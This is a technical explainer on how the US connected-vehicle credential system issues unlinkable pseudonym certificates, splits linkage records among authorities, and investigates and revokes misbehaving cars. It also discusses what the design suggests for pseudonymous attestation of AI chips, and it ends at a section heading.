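# Split linkage and misbehavior authorities in vehicle credential systems, and what they teach about unmasking AI chips

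## Why connected cars sign their messages under changing certificates

The Security Credential Management System (SCMS) is the US system of authorities that issues, links and revokes digital certificates for connected vehicles and roadside units. Crash Avoidance Metrics Partners, a research partnership of carmakers, developed it with support from the US Department of Transportation (USDOT). *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) sets out the design. Cars broadcast their position and speed by radio to one another (vehicle-to-vehicle, or V2V) and exchange messages with other things such as traffic signals (vehicle-to-everything, or V2X). Each car signs its broadcasts so that receivers can trust them, and it keeps changing the certificate it signs with so that it is hard to track. Several authorities each hold part of the records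 that link a car's certificates, and they can combine those parts to cut off a car that sends false messages.

A similar problem arises with the specialized chips that train and run AI models. A regulator, or the parties to an international agreement, may want those chips to send attestation reports, which are signed statements about a chip's identity, configuration or activity that a remote party can check. Owners have reasons to resist, since competitors and foreign governments would be interested in a running record of who operates which hardware. As a compromise, each chip could report under a pseudonym, and the overseer would learn who owns it only after someone breaks a rule. The vehicle system is a detailed design for a closely related arrangement.

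### What a car broadcasts

A basic safety message is a short signed broadcast, sent up to ten times a second, that nearby cars use to predict collisions. SAE International's *SAE J2735_202409* (2024) is the current edition of the industry standard that defines its format. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), a proposal by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require radios for these messages in new cars, lists the contents. Each message would give the time to within a millisecond, the car's latitude and longitude to within 1.5 meters, and its elevation, speed, heading, acceleration and rate of turn. It would also give the steering wheel angle, whether the car is in a forward or reverse gear, and the car's length and width. Up to 23 past positions would trace roughly the last 300 meters of travel, which is also about the distance the radio needs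 to reach.

The proposal barred messages from including the vehicle identification number, any owner code, or anything else that someone could trace to an individual without unreasonable cost or effort. A receiver still needs to tell whether ten messages all came from one car or five each came from two, so each message carries a Temporary ID, a random four-byte number. NHTSA was also concerned that a very exact length and width could help to pick out one vehicle over time, and it settled on a tolerance of 0.2 meters.

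### Why receivers need a signature

Two cars that meet at a junction have no history with each other. The Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study (2022), a joint program of transportation agencies, points out that conventional computer security assumes the sender and receiver have already established some trust. Doing so in advance is impractical on the road. Without some check, anyone with a transmitter could send a false warning that a car is braking hard just ahead.

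Brecht and colleagues report a risk assessment which found that the main danger was drivers switching the system off after too many false warnings. It found no direct risk to life, but it assumed that the applications only warn the driver and never control the car. The assessment is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

The remedy is public-key cryptography, in which each device holds a private key, a secret number, and a matching public key that it can show to anyone. A few terms from this field recur throughout the vehicle design:

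- A hash function condenses data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Any change to the data gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the data.
- A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from the hash of a message and its own private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody altered it on the way.
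- A certificate is a small file that vouches for a public key. It contains the key, the dates between which it is valid, and the signature of the body that issued it.
- A certificate authority is that issuing body. Its own certificate bears the signature of a higher authority, and so on up to a root that all devices trust.
- Revocation withdraws trust from a certificate before it expires. A certificate revocation list (CRL) is the signed list by which receivers recognize and reject revoked devices.

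A receiving car first computes the hash of the message and timestamp, then checks the signature with the public key in the sender's certificate, checks the certificate's dates, follows the chain of authorities up to the root, and finally looks for the certificate on the CRL. According to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security* (2024), the receiving device ignores a message that lacks a valid certificate or comes from a device on the list.

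A valid signature shows that an approved device sent the message, but not that the message is true. A car with a broken position sensor, or one whose owner has tampered with the unit, will sign wrong positions with a valid key. The Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study gives as examples a message that places the sender hundreds of miles from the receiving car and one that reports a speed of 150 miles an hour. The system therefore also needs a way to withdraw approval from a device.

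### Trust, privacy and removal

The simplest scheme would give each car one certificate that lasts for years. NHTSA considered this and recognized that an observer could link all of a car's messages by their shared certificate, without any further information. Someone with receivers at a few dozen junctions could log when each car went by. Naming the driver would require information from outside the system. But most private cars have a single registered owner, as Brecht and colleagues note, so a long record of one car's journeys would help considerably to identify a person.

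The design therefore uses two kinds of credential. A device shows its long-term enrollment certificate to the authorities to obtain other certificates, and never broadcasts it. The device signs its broadcasts under short-lived pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identifier. In the planned scheme, a car switches pseudonym certificates about every five minutes. Its Temporary ID changes at the same moment, because an unchanged ID would link the old certificate to the new one.

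The privacy goal is limited. Brecht and colleagues use "unlinkability" to mean that two transmissions become harder to attribute to one device the farther apart they are in time and space. The certificates should prevent a match between a broadcast on one side of town and another an hour later on the other side, but an eavesdropper who hears every message can still follow a car from each position to the next.

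The design has to meet three conflicting demands. Receivers must be able to trust messages from cars they have never encountered. Honest drivers must be hard to track, even for insiders (people with access to an authority's records). And the authorities must be able to remove a bad device. If all cars signed with one shared key, receivers could check every message and nobody could tell the cars apart by their credentials, but the authorities could not remove one car without removing all of them. If a single authority instead kept a register of every car's certificates, it could easily remove a bad car, but any employee with access to the register and a stock of recorded broadcasts could reconstruct a driver's movements.

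### Who knows what

The SCMS keeps something like that register and splits it. The table gives the bodies that matter most for privacy.

| Authority | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollment Certificate Authority | Which devices qualified for the system, and their enrollment certificates | Which pseudonym certificates those devices later receive |
| Registration Authority (RA) | Which device is asking for certificates | The contents of the certificates it delivers, which reach it encrypted |
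| Pseudonym Certificate Authority (PCA) | The contents of each certificate it makes | Which device receives it, and which certificates go to the same device |
| Linkage Authorities (LA), two of them | Each its own half of the hidden value by which a device's certificates can later be linked | The other half |
| Misbehavior Authority (MA) | Reports of false messages, with the certificates that signed them | Which device is behind a reported certificate, unless other authorities help |
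| Location Obscurer Proxy | The network address from which a device connects | The encrypted contents of what it passes on |

Names vary slightly between documents. For example, USDOT's *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS) Part 2 of 2* calls the PCA the "Authorization CA". Other bodies, such as the root authority and the policy-setting SCMS Manager, maintain the chain of trust and the rules.

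According to Brecht and colleagues, the split is meant to ensure that at least two components would have to collude to gain meaningful information for tracking a device. How much protection this gives depends on who runs the components. The paper's discussion of insiders requires a separate organization for each component, but its description of the structure allows one organization to combine several roles "with proper separation". A real deployment may therefore have fewer independent organizations than there are roles in the table.

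### Why twenty certificates a week

At full capacity, the system would serve about 300 million vehicles and issue about 300 billion certificates a year. These are planning figures for a fleet in which nearly every vehicle has a radio. Brecht and colleagues believed that the largest existing certificate system was the one for Europay, Mastercard and Visa payment cards, which issued single-digit billions of certificates a year.

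The total depends on how many certificates each car gets. In an early field trial, the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, each certificate was valid for a single five-minute slot, so a car needed 105,120 a year. Since many cars rarely connect to the authorities, a car might need to carry three years' supply, or more than 300,000 certificates. At the 117 bytes per certificate that NHTSA assumed, that is about 37 megabytes. A phone could easily store that much, but Brecht and colleagues call the scheme prohibitively expensive in automotive-grade storage. Over 95 percent of the certificates would also expire unused while the car was parked, because the average American commutes for less than an hour a day.

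The designers instead adapted a model from the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, a European industry group. Each certificate is valid for a week, and a car has at least 20 valid at once and stores enough for one to three years. A car then needs a little over 1,000 certificates a year, about a hundredth of the earlier number.

USDOT's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS) Technical Primer* (2019) attributes the figure of 20 certificates a week to an average of two hours' driving a day. It says early work found this enough to keep such drivers anonymous, but gives no measurement. Twenty certificates at five minutes each last 100 minutes, so a car driven two hours a day uses each one about eight times a week. A listener who picks up the same certificate on Monday and again on Thursday knows that it came from the same car. Brecht and colleagues accept this, reasoning that the link breaks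 when the week ends. For taxis that drive 12 hours a day, the New York City pilot negotiated 60 certificates a week, but a taxi still uses all of them within five hours.

Certificates that are valid together also create a weakness that the five-minute slots did not have. Someone who extracts the keys from one device can sign with all of its current certificates at once and appear as 20 cars, enough to fake a traffic jam. Security researchers call posing as many participants a Sybil attack. The RA limits the attack by allowing each device only one set of certificates per period, but an attacker can still use every certificate in that set. Enlarging the set for privacy therefore gives an attacker more false cars, and a New York taxi's unit could pose as 60.

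The number of certificates also makes it harder to remove a car. A three-year stock at 20 a week is 3,120 certificates. The design requires every receiver to have room for at least 10,000 CRL entries, so if each certificate needed its own entry, three revoked cars would nearly fill the list. The system could instead drop the list and refuse new certificates to bad cars, but this would work only if all cars had to get new ones often, and Brecht and colleagues doubted that cars would have the connectivity for that. Their solution puts a linkage value in every certificate, so that one entry on the list covers all of a revoked car's remaining certificates.

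### Linking, revoking and unmasking

"Identifying" a misbehaving car can refer to three different acts. Linking means showing that two certificates belong to the same device. Revoking means withdrawing trust in a device's messages. Unmasking means learning which physical device or owner a certificate belongs to.

Linking, revoking and unmasking call for different records. Anyone with a radio can connect two messages signed under the same certificate, but linking two different certificates from their linkage values takes information from both LAs. Revoking builds on linking, because receivers must recognize all the certificates that the bad car still holds. Neither requires a name. Unmasking needs a path from a certificate back to a device or a person. In the US procedure, the MA has the certificate traced to an enrollment certificate, so that the RA can refuse to issue that device more certificates.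 NHTSA observes that the driver's name would still have to come from information outside the V2V system.

For cars, that is usually far enough. Once other cars ignore a vehicle's false messages, they do no more harm, whoever owns the vehicle. But an AI chip can keep computing after an overseer stops believing its reports, so the overseer will probably need to know where the chip is and who controls it.

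## How certificates are issued so that no single authority can link them

A linkage value lets the authorities revoke all of a misbehaving car's certificates at once, but it also means somebody could, in principle, list those certificates. The risk is greatest when certificates are issued, because an ordinary certificate authority learns which ones it sent to which customer. The SCMS uses cryptography to keep that knowledge from the RA, the PCA and each LA, even though they all help issue the certificates.

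The core of the scheme comes from a 2013 conference paper by Whyte and colleagues, *A Security Credential Management System for V2V Communications*, and Brecht and colleagues describe a later version. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has since standardized the exchange between cars and authorities as IEEE 1609.2.1. It published the first edition in December 2020 (IEEE, 2020) and later replaced it with the current edition (IEEE, 2022). Boldyreva, Kumar and Sun (2024) describe the standard's version of the protocol mathematically in *Provable Security Analysis of Butterfly Key Mechanism Protocol in IEEE 1609.2.1 Standard*.

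Pseudonym certificates became authorization certificates when the PCA got its newer name. *Performance Analysis of Security Certificate Management System in Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X)* (2023) attributes the renaming to the 2022 edition, but the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS)*, a training module from about December 2020, already uses the authority's new name. The module still uses "pseudonym certificate" for an authorization certificate that hides its holder's identity.

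### One request from start to finish

A device joins the system before it ever broadcasts. According to *Performance Analysis of Security Certificate Management System in Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X)*, it registers a public key with the Enrollment Certificate Authority before leaving the factory, then signs its request for an enrollment certificate with the matching private key. In the design of Brecht and colleagues, a separate body called the Device Configuration Manager vouches that the device is eligible. After that, the car makes a single request for pseudonym certificates, which goes through six steps:

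1. The car generates seeds for its future keys, signs the request with its enrollment key, encrypts it for the RA and sends it through the location obscurer proxy.
2. The RA decrypts the request and checks the signature, the enrollment certificate and whether the car has already made another request. It expands the seeds into a separate request for each certificate, attaches an encrypted half of a linkage value from each LA, and shuffles these requests with those of other cars.
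3. The RA sends the requests to the PCA one certificate at a time. Each request consists of a draft certificate, a key for encrypting the reply, the two encrypted halves and a hash that serves as a reference number.
4. The PCA decrypts the two halves, combines them into the linkage value and adds it to the certificate. It also alters the public key, signs the certificate and encrypts the result for the car.
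5. The PCA signs the encrypted packet and returns it to the RA.
6. The RA sorts the packets by car, bundles each week's certificates into a batch and holds the batches for download.

After a single request from the car, the RA keeps preparing new batches of certificates until the car stops collecting them for an extended period. The car decides when to download and how much. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, this also helps privacy, because the PCA makes the certificates at times unrelated to the car's request and so cannot group them by time of arrival.

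### Hiding where the car connects

The RA identifies the car from its enrollment certificate. If it also saw the network address the car connected from, it could often work out where the car was, for example at the owner's home or beside a particular roadside unit.

The location obscurer proxy hides the car's network address from the RA. It replaces that address with its own before forwarding the car's encrypted request, so every request appears to the RA to come from the proxy. Brecht and colleagues compare this to the address masquerading in many Internet routers, which lets several computers in a home share one public address. Reports about other cars' misbehavior take the same route, so neither the RA nor the MA learns the address of the car that sent them.

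The proxy removes only the address, so the RA still learns when and how often each car connects. That may reveal something about the owner's habits, though not the car's location.

### How one request yields thousands of keys

Normally a device that wants a certificate generates a key pair and sends the public key to the certificate authority. A car getting a three-year stock of 3,120 certificates this way would have to send 3,120 public keys for signing and another 3,120 for encrypting the replies. At 33 bytes per key, the upload would be about 200 kilobytes, and the car would have to generate and send more keys whenever it needed more certificates.

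Butterfly keys avoid this by letting the RA derive the public keys from a short seed while the private keys stay in the car. They rely on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve, as used here, is a huge but finite set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a fixed point G to itself a times gives the point aG. A computer can do this quickly even when a has 78 digits. Recovering a from aG is called the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it on an ordinary computer. This lets a serve as a private key and aG as the matching public key.

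Points also add in the same way as the numbers behind them: aG + bG = (a + b)G. Someone who has only the public key aG can therefore add bG to get the public key that matches a + b, without learning a. The protocol does this twice. Below, i is the number of the week and j is the number of the certificate within that week.

- The car picks a secret number a and computes A = aG. This is the "caterpillar" key pair. The car sends the RA the point A and the key to an expansion function f, which turns each pair (i, j) into a number that looks random.
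- For each certificate, the RA computes a "cocoon" public key, B = A + f(i, j)G. The matching private key is a + f(i, j), which the RA cannot compute because it does not know a.
- The PCA picks a fresh random number c for each certificate and computes the "butterfly" public key, B + cG. This is the key that the certificate vouches for.
- The car receives c in the encrypted reply and computes the private key, a + f(i, j) + c.

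In a toy version, private keys run from 0 to 100 and sums wrap round at 101. The car's secret a is 17. For the first certificate, f gives 40 and the PCA picks 25, so the private key is 17 + 40 + 25 = 82. For the second, f gives 73 and the PCA picks 58, so the sum is 148, which wraps round to 47. The RA knows 40 and 73, and the PCA knows 25 and 58. Only the car knows 17, so the two authorities can't sign as the car even if they pool their numbers.

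| Key | Public key | Private key | Who has the public key | Who has the private key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | A = aG | a | Car, RA | Car |
| Cocoon | A + f(i, j)G | a + f(i, j) | Car, RA, PCA | Car |
| Butterfly | A + f(i, j)G + cG | a + f(i, j) + c | Car, PCA and, once the car broadcasts it, anyone in range | Car |

The expansion function uses AES, a cipher that scrambles 128-bit blocks under a secret key. Brecht and colleagues build the input from 32 zero bits, the week number, the certificate number and 32 more zero bits. They add 1, 2 and 3 separately to this input to get three blocks, encrypt each block, and combine each result with the block that produced it by exclusive-or (explained below with the linkage values). Joining the three outputs gives a 384-bit number, and f(i, j) is the remainder when this number is divided by the size of the curve. The curve needs only a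 256-bit number, but starting from a longer one leaves almost no bias in the remainder.

Deriving thousands of keys from one secret might make one of them easier for an attacker to find than an ordinary key. Brecht and colleagues address this concern with a proof by contradiction. Suppose the attacker had a program that takes q butterfly public keys and returns the private key for one of them. He could use it to find the private key a of any ordinary public key A. He would pick q random offsets, multiply each by G, add each result to A, and give the program the resulting keys. The program would return the sum of a and one of the offsets. In the paper's version, he guesses which offset to subtract and is right one time in q. He could also subtract each in turn and check the result against A. Either way, he would have solved the discrete logarithm problem, so if that problem is hard, no such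 program can exist.

The proof treats the output of f as truly random and covers only the theft of private keys, not whether two certificates from one car look unrelated. Boldyreva and colleagues, whose paper was the first to formally analyze the protocol's privacy, observe that the earlier papers only described it.

### Why the RA cannot recognize the certificates

The RA derives all of a car's cocoon keys, so it knows which ones belong together. If the PCA put those keys into the certificates unchanged, the RA could keep a list of them for each car and compare it with certificates picked up by roadside receivers. The RA would then have a register linking certificates to cars, which the design is supposed to prevent.

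The PCA's random term prevents the RA from matching a certificate seen on the road to the cocoon key it came from. Since c is equally likely to be any number in the allowed range, B + cG is equally likely to be any point, whatever B was.

This would not help if the RA could read the reply as it passed through, so the PCA encrypts the certificate and c together for the car. The car sends a second set of butterfly seeds (a caterpillar encryption key H = hG and a second expansion function), from which the RA derives a different encryption key for each certificate. If the car used one encryption key for every certificate, the PCA would see that key on all the car's requests and could group them.

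The RA could still try to substitute its own encryption key, read the reply and re-encrypt it for the car. The PCA signs the encrypted packet to expose such a swap, because the RA cannot produce that signature for a packet it has encrypted itself. As Boldyreva and colleagues describe the protocol, the car checks this signature before it decrypts anything. It then verifies the certificate and confirms that the public key inside equals its own cocoon key plus cG.

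In practice the SCMS issues "implicit" certificates, which save space by leaving out the public key. A receiver calculates the key from the certificate and the issuer's public key. The formulas differ slightly from those above, but Brecht and colleagues explain that issuing an implicit certificate itself changes the public key, so the RA cannot match the key in a request with the final key.

### Why the PCA cannot group the certificates

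The PCA sees every certificate, so the RA has to keep it from linking those that belong to one car. The PCA receives cocoon keys with no car's identity attached. Two cocoon keys from one car differ by a multiple of G that depends on f, and the PCA does not have the key to f, so they look unrelated. But if the RA forwarded requests as it made them, the PCA could reasonably guess that 20 consecutive requests came from one car.

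The RA therefore collects requests from many cars and sends them on in random order, recording the order so that it can return each reply to the right car. In the SCMS proof of concept, the RA shuffles 10,000 requests at a time or a day's worth, whichever comes first.

How well this works depends on how many cars are in the pile, which the rule does not fix. Brecht and colleagues appear to be counting requests for single certificates. If so, 10,000 requests could be one week's certificates for 500 cars, and two certificates the PCA picked at random from that pile would belong to the same car about once in 526 tries. But a new car may request three years' certificates at once, and three such cars would nearly fill the pile. Two certificates picked at random would then belong to the same car almost one time in three.

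A small deployment has a worse problem, because if only one car sends a request on a given day, the RA has nothing to mix it with. At the planned national scale of 300 billion certificates a year, the system would issue about 9,500 certificates a second, and a single RA handling them all would fill a pile in about one second. At any scale, an RA could improve the mixing by gradually sending the PCA the requests for a new car's later weeks, since the car will not need those certificates for months. A minimum number of cars per pile would be a better rule than a minimum number of requests.

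### What the current standard changed

The standard keeps this division of work and adds options. Bouncy Castle's *Package org.bouncycastle.oer.its.ieee1609dot2dot1*, the documentation of an open-source cryptography library, lists the choices for the key material in a car's request. Under the "original" choice, which follows the design papers, the car sends a caterpillar signing key, a caterpillar encryption key and two 128-bit expansion keys. Under "unified" and "compact unified", it sends one expansion key and no separate encryption key.

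With 33-byte public keys, the newer variants cut the key material a car sends from 98 bytes to 49. This saves little for a car that makes one request in its life. The change probably helps the authorities more, because the RA derives one series of keys for each car instead of two. Boldyreva and colleagues credit Simplicio and colleagues (2018) with suggesting that cars could stop sending separate encryption keys. For the compact variant, the message definitions published by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, require the RA to omit the encryption key from its request to the PCA, so the cocoon signing key is used for both signing and encryption.

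The same definitions include a setting for butterfly keys with explicit certificates, which contain the full public key. The request format published by Osmocom, an open-source project for mobile communications, also lets a device use a plain encryption key instead of butterfly keys. This makes sense for a roadside unit, which doesn't move and so has no journeys to conceal.

The standard covers only part of the system. Its title refers to interfaces for "end entities", meaning cars, roadside units and other devices that use certificates. Around December 2020, the U.S. Department of Transportation described the interfaces among the authorities as documented but not formally standardized. Early pilot deployments had used an older interface from Crash Avoidance Metrics Partners, and newer deployments were moving to the standard.

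The standard has also kept the elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem. An RA that had saved the encrypted replies could then decrypt them and learn, years later, which certificates each car had used. Brecht and colleagues warned that butterfly keys would need a redesign if such machines arrived. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) proposes a redesign that protects the public key for each certificate with encryption under the PCA's own key. The scheme uses ML-KEM, a method designed to withstand quantum computers. *An Efficient Key Expansion Method Applied to Security Credential Management System* (2025) addresses speed, and reports that its expansion method is thousands of times more efficient than the 2022 standard's at equal security strength.

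### How two halves make a linkage value

Butterfly keys, random terms and shuffling leave one car's certificates with nothing visible in common. Without linkage values, the MA could not revoke them all with one CRL entry. Linkage values connect the certificates, but the connection stays hidden until both LAs help to reveal it.

Each LA begins with a random 128-bit number for each car's set of certificates, the initial linkage seed ls(0). Every week it computes a new seed from the last one:

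ls(i) = H(la_id, ls(i−1))

Here la_id is a 32-bit number that identifies the LA, and H is the first 16 bytes of the output of SHA-256, a standard hash function. Anyone who has the seed for week 30 can compute the seed for every later week. Computing the seed for week 29 would mean reversing the hash, which nobody can feasibly do. The authorities can therefore publish a bad car's current seeds to revoke its later certificates without exposing where the car went in earlier weeks.

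From each weekly seed, the LA computes one pre-linkage value for each certificate. It encrypts its own identifier and the certificate number j with AES, using the seed as the key, combines the result with the input by exclusive-or, and keeps the first nine bytes:

plv(i, j) = first 9 bytes of [AES(ls(i); la_id, j) XOR (la_id, j)]

For a three-year stock of certificates, each LA must compute 156 hashes and 3,120 AES encryptions per car, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. The LAs can also prepare the values in advance.

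Each LA encrypts its pre-linkage values one by one for the PCA but hands them to the RA. The RA knows which car a request is for and attaches one value from each LA, but it cannot read them. The PCA can read them, but it does not know the car. It combines the two into the linkage value that goes into the certificate:

lv(i, j) = plv₁(i, j) XOR plv₂(i, j)

When the RA needs more pre-linkage values for a car, it sends each LA a linkage chain identifier to indicate which chain of seeds to continue. The identifier is the chain's initial seed encrypted under that LA's public key, so the RA can store it but cannot decrypt it. The LA decrypts it and continues the chain without needing to know which car the chain belongs to.

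XOR, or exclusive-or, compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. With 8-bit values in place of 72-bit ones, suppose the first LA's half is 10110010 and the second's is 01101100:

| | |
|---|---|
| First LA's half | 10110010 |
| Second LA's half | 01101100 |
| Linkage value in the certificate | 11011110 |

Suppose an employee of the first LA has a recording of broadcasts and wants to find the certificate that contains his half, 10110010. One certificate has the linkage value 11011110, which would fit if the other half were 01101100. A certificate from a different car has the value 00000111, which would fit if the other half were 10110101. Each of the 256 possible linkage values has exactly one second half that would produce it, and he has no reason to think any second half is more likely than the others. He therefore can't use his half to work out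 which certificate it went into.

That would be literally true if the halves were random, but they are generated with AES. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every possible seed for the second LA and look for a pattern across many certificates. The seeds are 128 bits long, so no real computer could try them all. The protection therefore depends on AES remaining secure and on the second LA keeping its seeds secret.

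The PCA sees both halves of every linkage value, but it does not have the seeds. Without a seed, the 20 pre-linkage values that an LA derives for a car in one week look no more alike than if they belonged to 20 different cars.

### Whether nine bytes are enough

Two cars could by chance get the same linkage value. If the MA then revoked one of them, receivers would also reject a certificate belonging to the other. Longer values make such a collision less likely, but they make every certificate larger and use more of a radio channel that is already short of capacity. The designers chose nine bytes, or 72 bits. Since a receiver checks the linkage value together with the week, only collisions within the same week matter.

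Brecht and colleagues estimate how often two linkage values would collide if 250 million cars had an average of 40 certificates a week each, twice the planned minimum. That makes 10 billion linkage values in use at once, which they round to 2³³. They take the number of pairs as 2⁶⁶. With 2⁷² possible values, they expect 2⁶⁶ / 2⁷² = 1/64 of a collision per week, or about one every 64 weeks.

Ten billion values form 10 billion × (10 billion − 1) / 2 pairs, or about 5 × 10¹⁹. With about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible values, the expected rate is one collision in about 94 weeks. The paper's rate is higher mainly because squaring the number of values counts each pair twice. Rounding 10 billion down to 2³³, about 8.6 billion, offsets part of the error.

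Either figure is low enough, since most collisions would involve two honest cars and nobody would notice them. The paper estimates fewer than one harmful collision a century if the authorities revoke under 1 percent of cars. The exact count at a rate of 1 percent is about one every 90 years, because either car in the pair could be the revoked one. In a harmful collision, other cars would ignore the honest car only while it was using that one certificate, and only until the end of the week.

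The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of certificates, so issuing each car 20 certificates a week instead of 40 would raise the expected interval between collisions from 94 weeks to about 378. Shortening the linkage value by one byte, to eight, would produce between two and three collisions every week among the same 10 billion values.

### What each authority keeps

Revocation requires the authorities to retrace these steps later, so each has to keep some records. The PCA stores a hash of the RA's request with the finished certificate, and the RA stores the same hash with the car's enrollment certificate. Anyone who held both sets of records could use the hash to match certificates to cars, without the linkage values. The U.S. Department of Transportation noted in its training module that, in practice, a deployment dealt with a provider who ran everything from the root authority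 down.

Brecht and colleagues list the records that the LAs, the PCA and the RA store for revocation. They list none for the location obscurer proxy, although its operator could log network addresses unless the rules forbid it. The last column of the table is an inference from the protocol. An RA that prepares batches for years must keep a car's seeds, so it stores more about each car than the records listed for revocation.

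| Authority | Records stored for revocation | Also needed to keep issuing certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Each LA | Initial linkage seed; pre-linkage values | Nothing more about the car, since the RA supplies the chain identifier |
| PCA | Certificate and its linkage value; both pre-linkage values, still encrypted, with their week and certificate numbers; hash of the RA's request | Nothing about individual cars |
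| RA | Enrollment certificate and its validity period; hash of its request to the PCA | Caterpillar public keys; keys to the expansion functions; linkage chain identifiers; encrypted batches awaiting download |

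## How a misbehaving car is investigated and revoked

The authorities keep these records so that they can act together when a car sends false messages. In an example from Brecht and colleagues, someone makes a car broadcast a position 3 meters to the left of its true one. Where traffic keeps right, the car then appears to be in the path of oncoming vehicles, and their drivers get false collision warnings. Suppose the car broadcasts false positions under one certificate on Tuesday and another on Wednesday. The MA has to find out that both certificates belong to the same car, and then get all other cars to ignore its remaining certificates.

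Some parts of this procedure are much better specified than others. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS) Part 1 of 2*, standards fully covered the creation and distribution of CRLs by December 2020 but did not yet cover the rest of misbehavior management, including the reports that cars send. The *SCMS CV Pilots Documentation* (2023), written for US connected vehicle pilots, has about 80 pages on how a car gets its pseudonym certificates and 12 on how it reports misbehavior.

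### Reporting a suspicious message

A car can test incoming messages for plausibility. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, warning signs include a car in mid-air, two cars in the same place, and a car that reports braking while it speeds up. The altered car in the example would show the second sign whenever its false position overlapped a real car in the next lane.

A car that detects something wrong stores the messages involved and puts them in a report with their signing certificates. It adds its own current pseudonym certificate and a signature, encrypts the report for the MA, and sends it to the RA through the location obscurer proxy. Brecht and colleagues had not settled the report's exact format when they wrote.

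The RA passes the report on but can't read it. The RA may well know who sent it, since a draft policy in *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), from an industry group called the 5G Automotive Association (5GAA), requires the RA to authenticate a car that submits a report. North America had no commonly accepted policy for these systems when 5GAA published the draft. The MA can read the report but sees only the reporter's pseudonym.

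The RA also mixes reports from many cars before forwarding them, so that the MA cannot work out a reporter's route from the order of arrival. This protection is only partial, because the MA can tell that reports signed under one certificate come from the same car, and each report concerns a particular place and time. The MA could therefore roughly trace the movements of a car that reports often for as long as the car reuses a certificate, which is at most a week.

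"Misbehavior" includes accidental faults such as a broken sensor, and the procedure treats them the same way as tampering. The designers expect manufacturers to catch some faults earlier by having cars check their messages before sending them. The MA does not act on every report. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, it judges whether the bad data significantly affects the system.

### Asking whether two certificates share a car

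Because cars change certificates every few minutes, the MA cannot just count reports against each certificate. Ten reports about ten certificates could mean that ten cars each had a brief glitch or that one car is persistently wrong. They could also come from one unit posing as ten cars.

In the example, the MA first sends the PCA a signed request containing the linkage values from Tuesday's and Wednesday's certificates. The PCA looks up the two encrypted halves it stored for each certificate and returns all four, which the MA cannot read. The MA then chooses one LA, sends it its half from each certificate, and asks whether both halves belong to the same device. The LA can answer yes or no without revealing anything else.

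One LA is enough because each LA derives all its halves for a car from a single chain of seeds. The first LA can therefore tell that two of its halves come from the same chain without knowing anything about the second LA's halves. It can do this only because the PCA has stored the halves separately and hands them over.

The paper leaves unclear how an LA identifies its encrypted halves when they come back. Each LA encrypts its halves with the PCA's public key, so it cannot decrypt them. It must either find the encrypted values in its own records or recreate them. The paper's list of what an LA stores includes the seed and the unencrypted half, but not the encrypted one.

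If the answer is yes, the MA learns that it is dealing with one car, but it doesn't learn the car's other certificates, its seeds or its enrollment certificate. Since a report includes the reporter's certificate, the MA could ask the same question about the reporters, to check whether ten accusers are really one device trying to get an honest car revoked.

Asking about one pair at a time can take many questions. With 100 suspicious certificates, the MA needs 99 questions if they all belong to one car, comparing the first with each of the others, and 4,950 if they belong to 100 different cars, because it has to compare every pair. Brecht and colleagues mention a possible extension that would let the MA submit many halves at once and have the LA reveal how they are related "in a controlled manner". They leave open how much an LA should tell the MA, and under what circumstances.

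### Revoking the car

Once the MA has decided that the car is misbehaving, it needs two more results. The RA must stop giving the car new certificates, and other cars must stop accepting the ones it already has. Both start from a single reported certificate:

1. The MA sends the PCA a signed request with the certificate's linkage value. The PCA returns the hash of the request that originally produced the certificate, and the network name of the RA that made that request.
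2. The MA sends the hash to that RA. The RA finds the enrollment certificate stored with the hash and adds it to an internal blocklist, without telling the MA which certificate it is.
3. The RA tells the MA which two LAs were involved and gives it a linkage chain identifier for each. If the car has certificates from more than one set of chains, which should be rare, the RA gives it several.
4. The MA sends each LA its own identifier. The LA decrypts it to recover the car's initial seed, hashes forward to the current week, and returns that week's seed with the LA's own ID.
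5. The MA adds both seeds to the CRL, which also states the current week and the IDs of the two LAs. The CRL Generator, a unit within the MA, signs the list and publishes it.

The block alone would work slowly, because a car with a full stock of certificates could keep sending accepted messages for up to three years. The CRL alone would eventually fail, because the car could keep collecting certificates after its entry dropped off the list.

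| Task | Who has to cooperate | What the MA receives |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether two certificates share a car | MA, PCA, one LA | Encrypted halves and a yes or no |
| Block the enrollment certificate | MA, PCA, RA | The request hash, but no identity |
| Put the car on the CRL | MA, PCA, RA, both LAs | The current seed from each LA |

Publishing a CRL entry takes both LAs because receivers need the complete linkage value to recognize a certificate, and they can compute it only by combining both halves. If one LA refused to release its seed, the MA could still have the car blocked from new certificates, but it could not give receivers a compact way to reject the old ones.

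The MA never learns who owns the car, but the reported messages show where and when the car misbehaved, as well as its length and width. The MA also learns which RA serves the car, which would reveal the make if a carmaker ran its own RA. The RA does not share the enrollment certificate, and nothing in the procedure requires the MA to see it.

Identifying a person would require further steps outside this procedure. In 5GAA's draft, the "subscriber" registered with the Enrollment Certificate Authority is the device's manufacturer or operator. For a private car, an investigator who persuaded the RA to reveal the enrollment certificate would probably still need the carmaker's sales records or a vehicle register. The draft also lets a subscriber ask for its own devices' certificates to be revoked, but it must identify itself to the MA to do so, so the MA knows from the start whose device it is.

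The procedure for roadside units is simpler, because their certificates contain no linkage values and so the LAs aren't involved. The MA gets the hashes for all of a unit's unexpired certificates from the RA, retrieves the certificates from the PCA, and lists each one separately by a shortened hash of about 8 bytes.

### How receivers recognize the car
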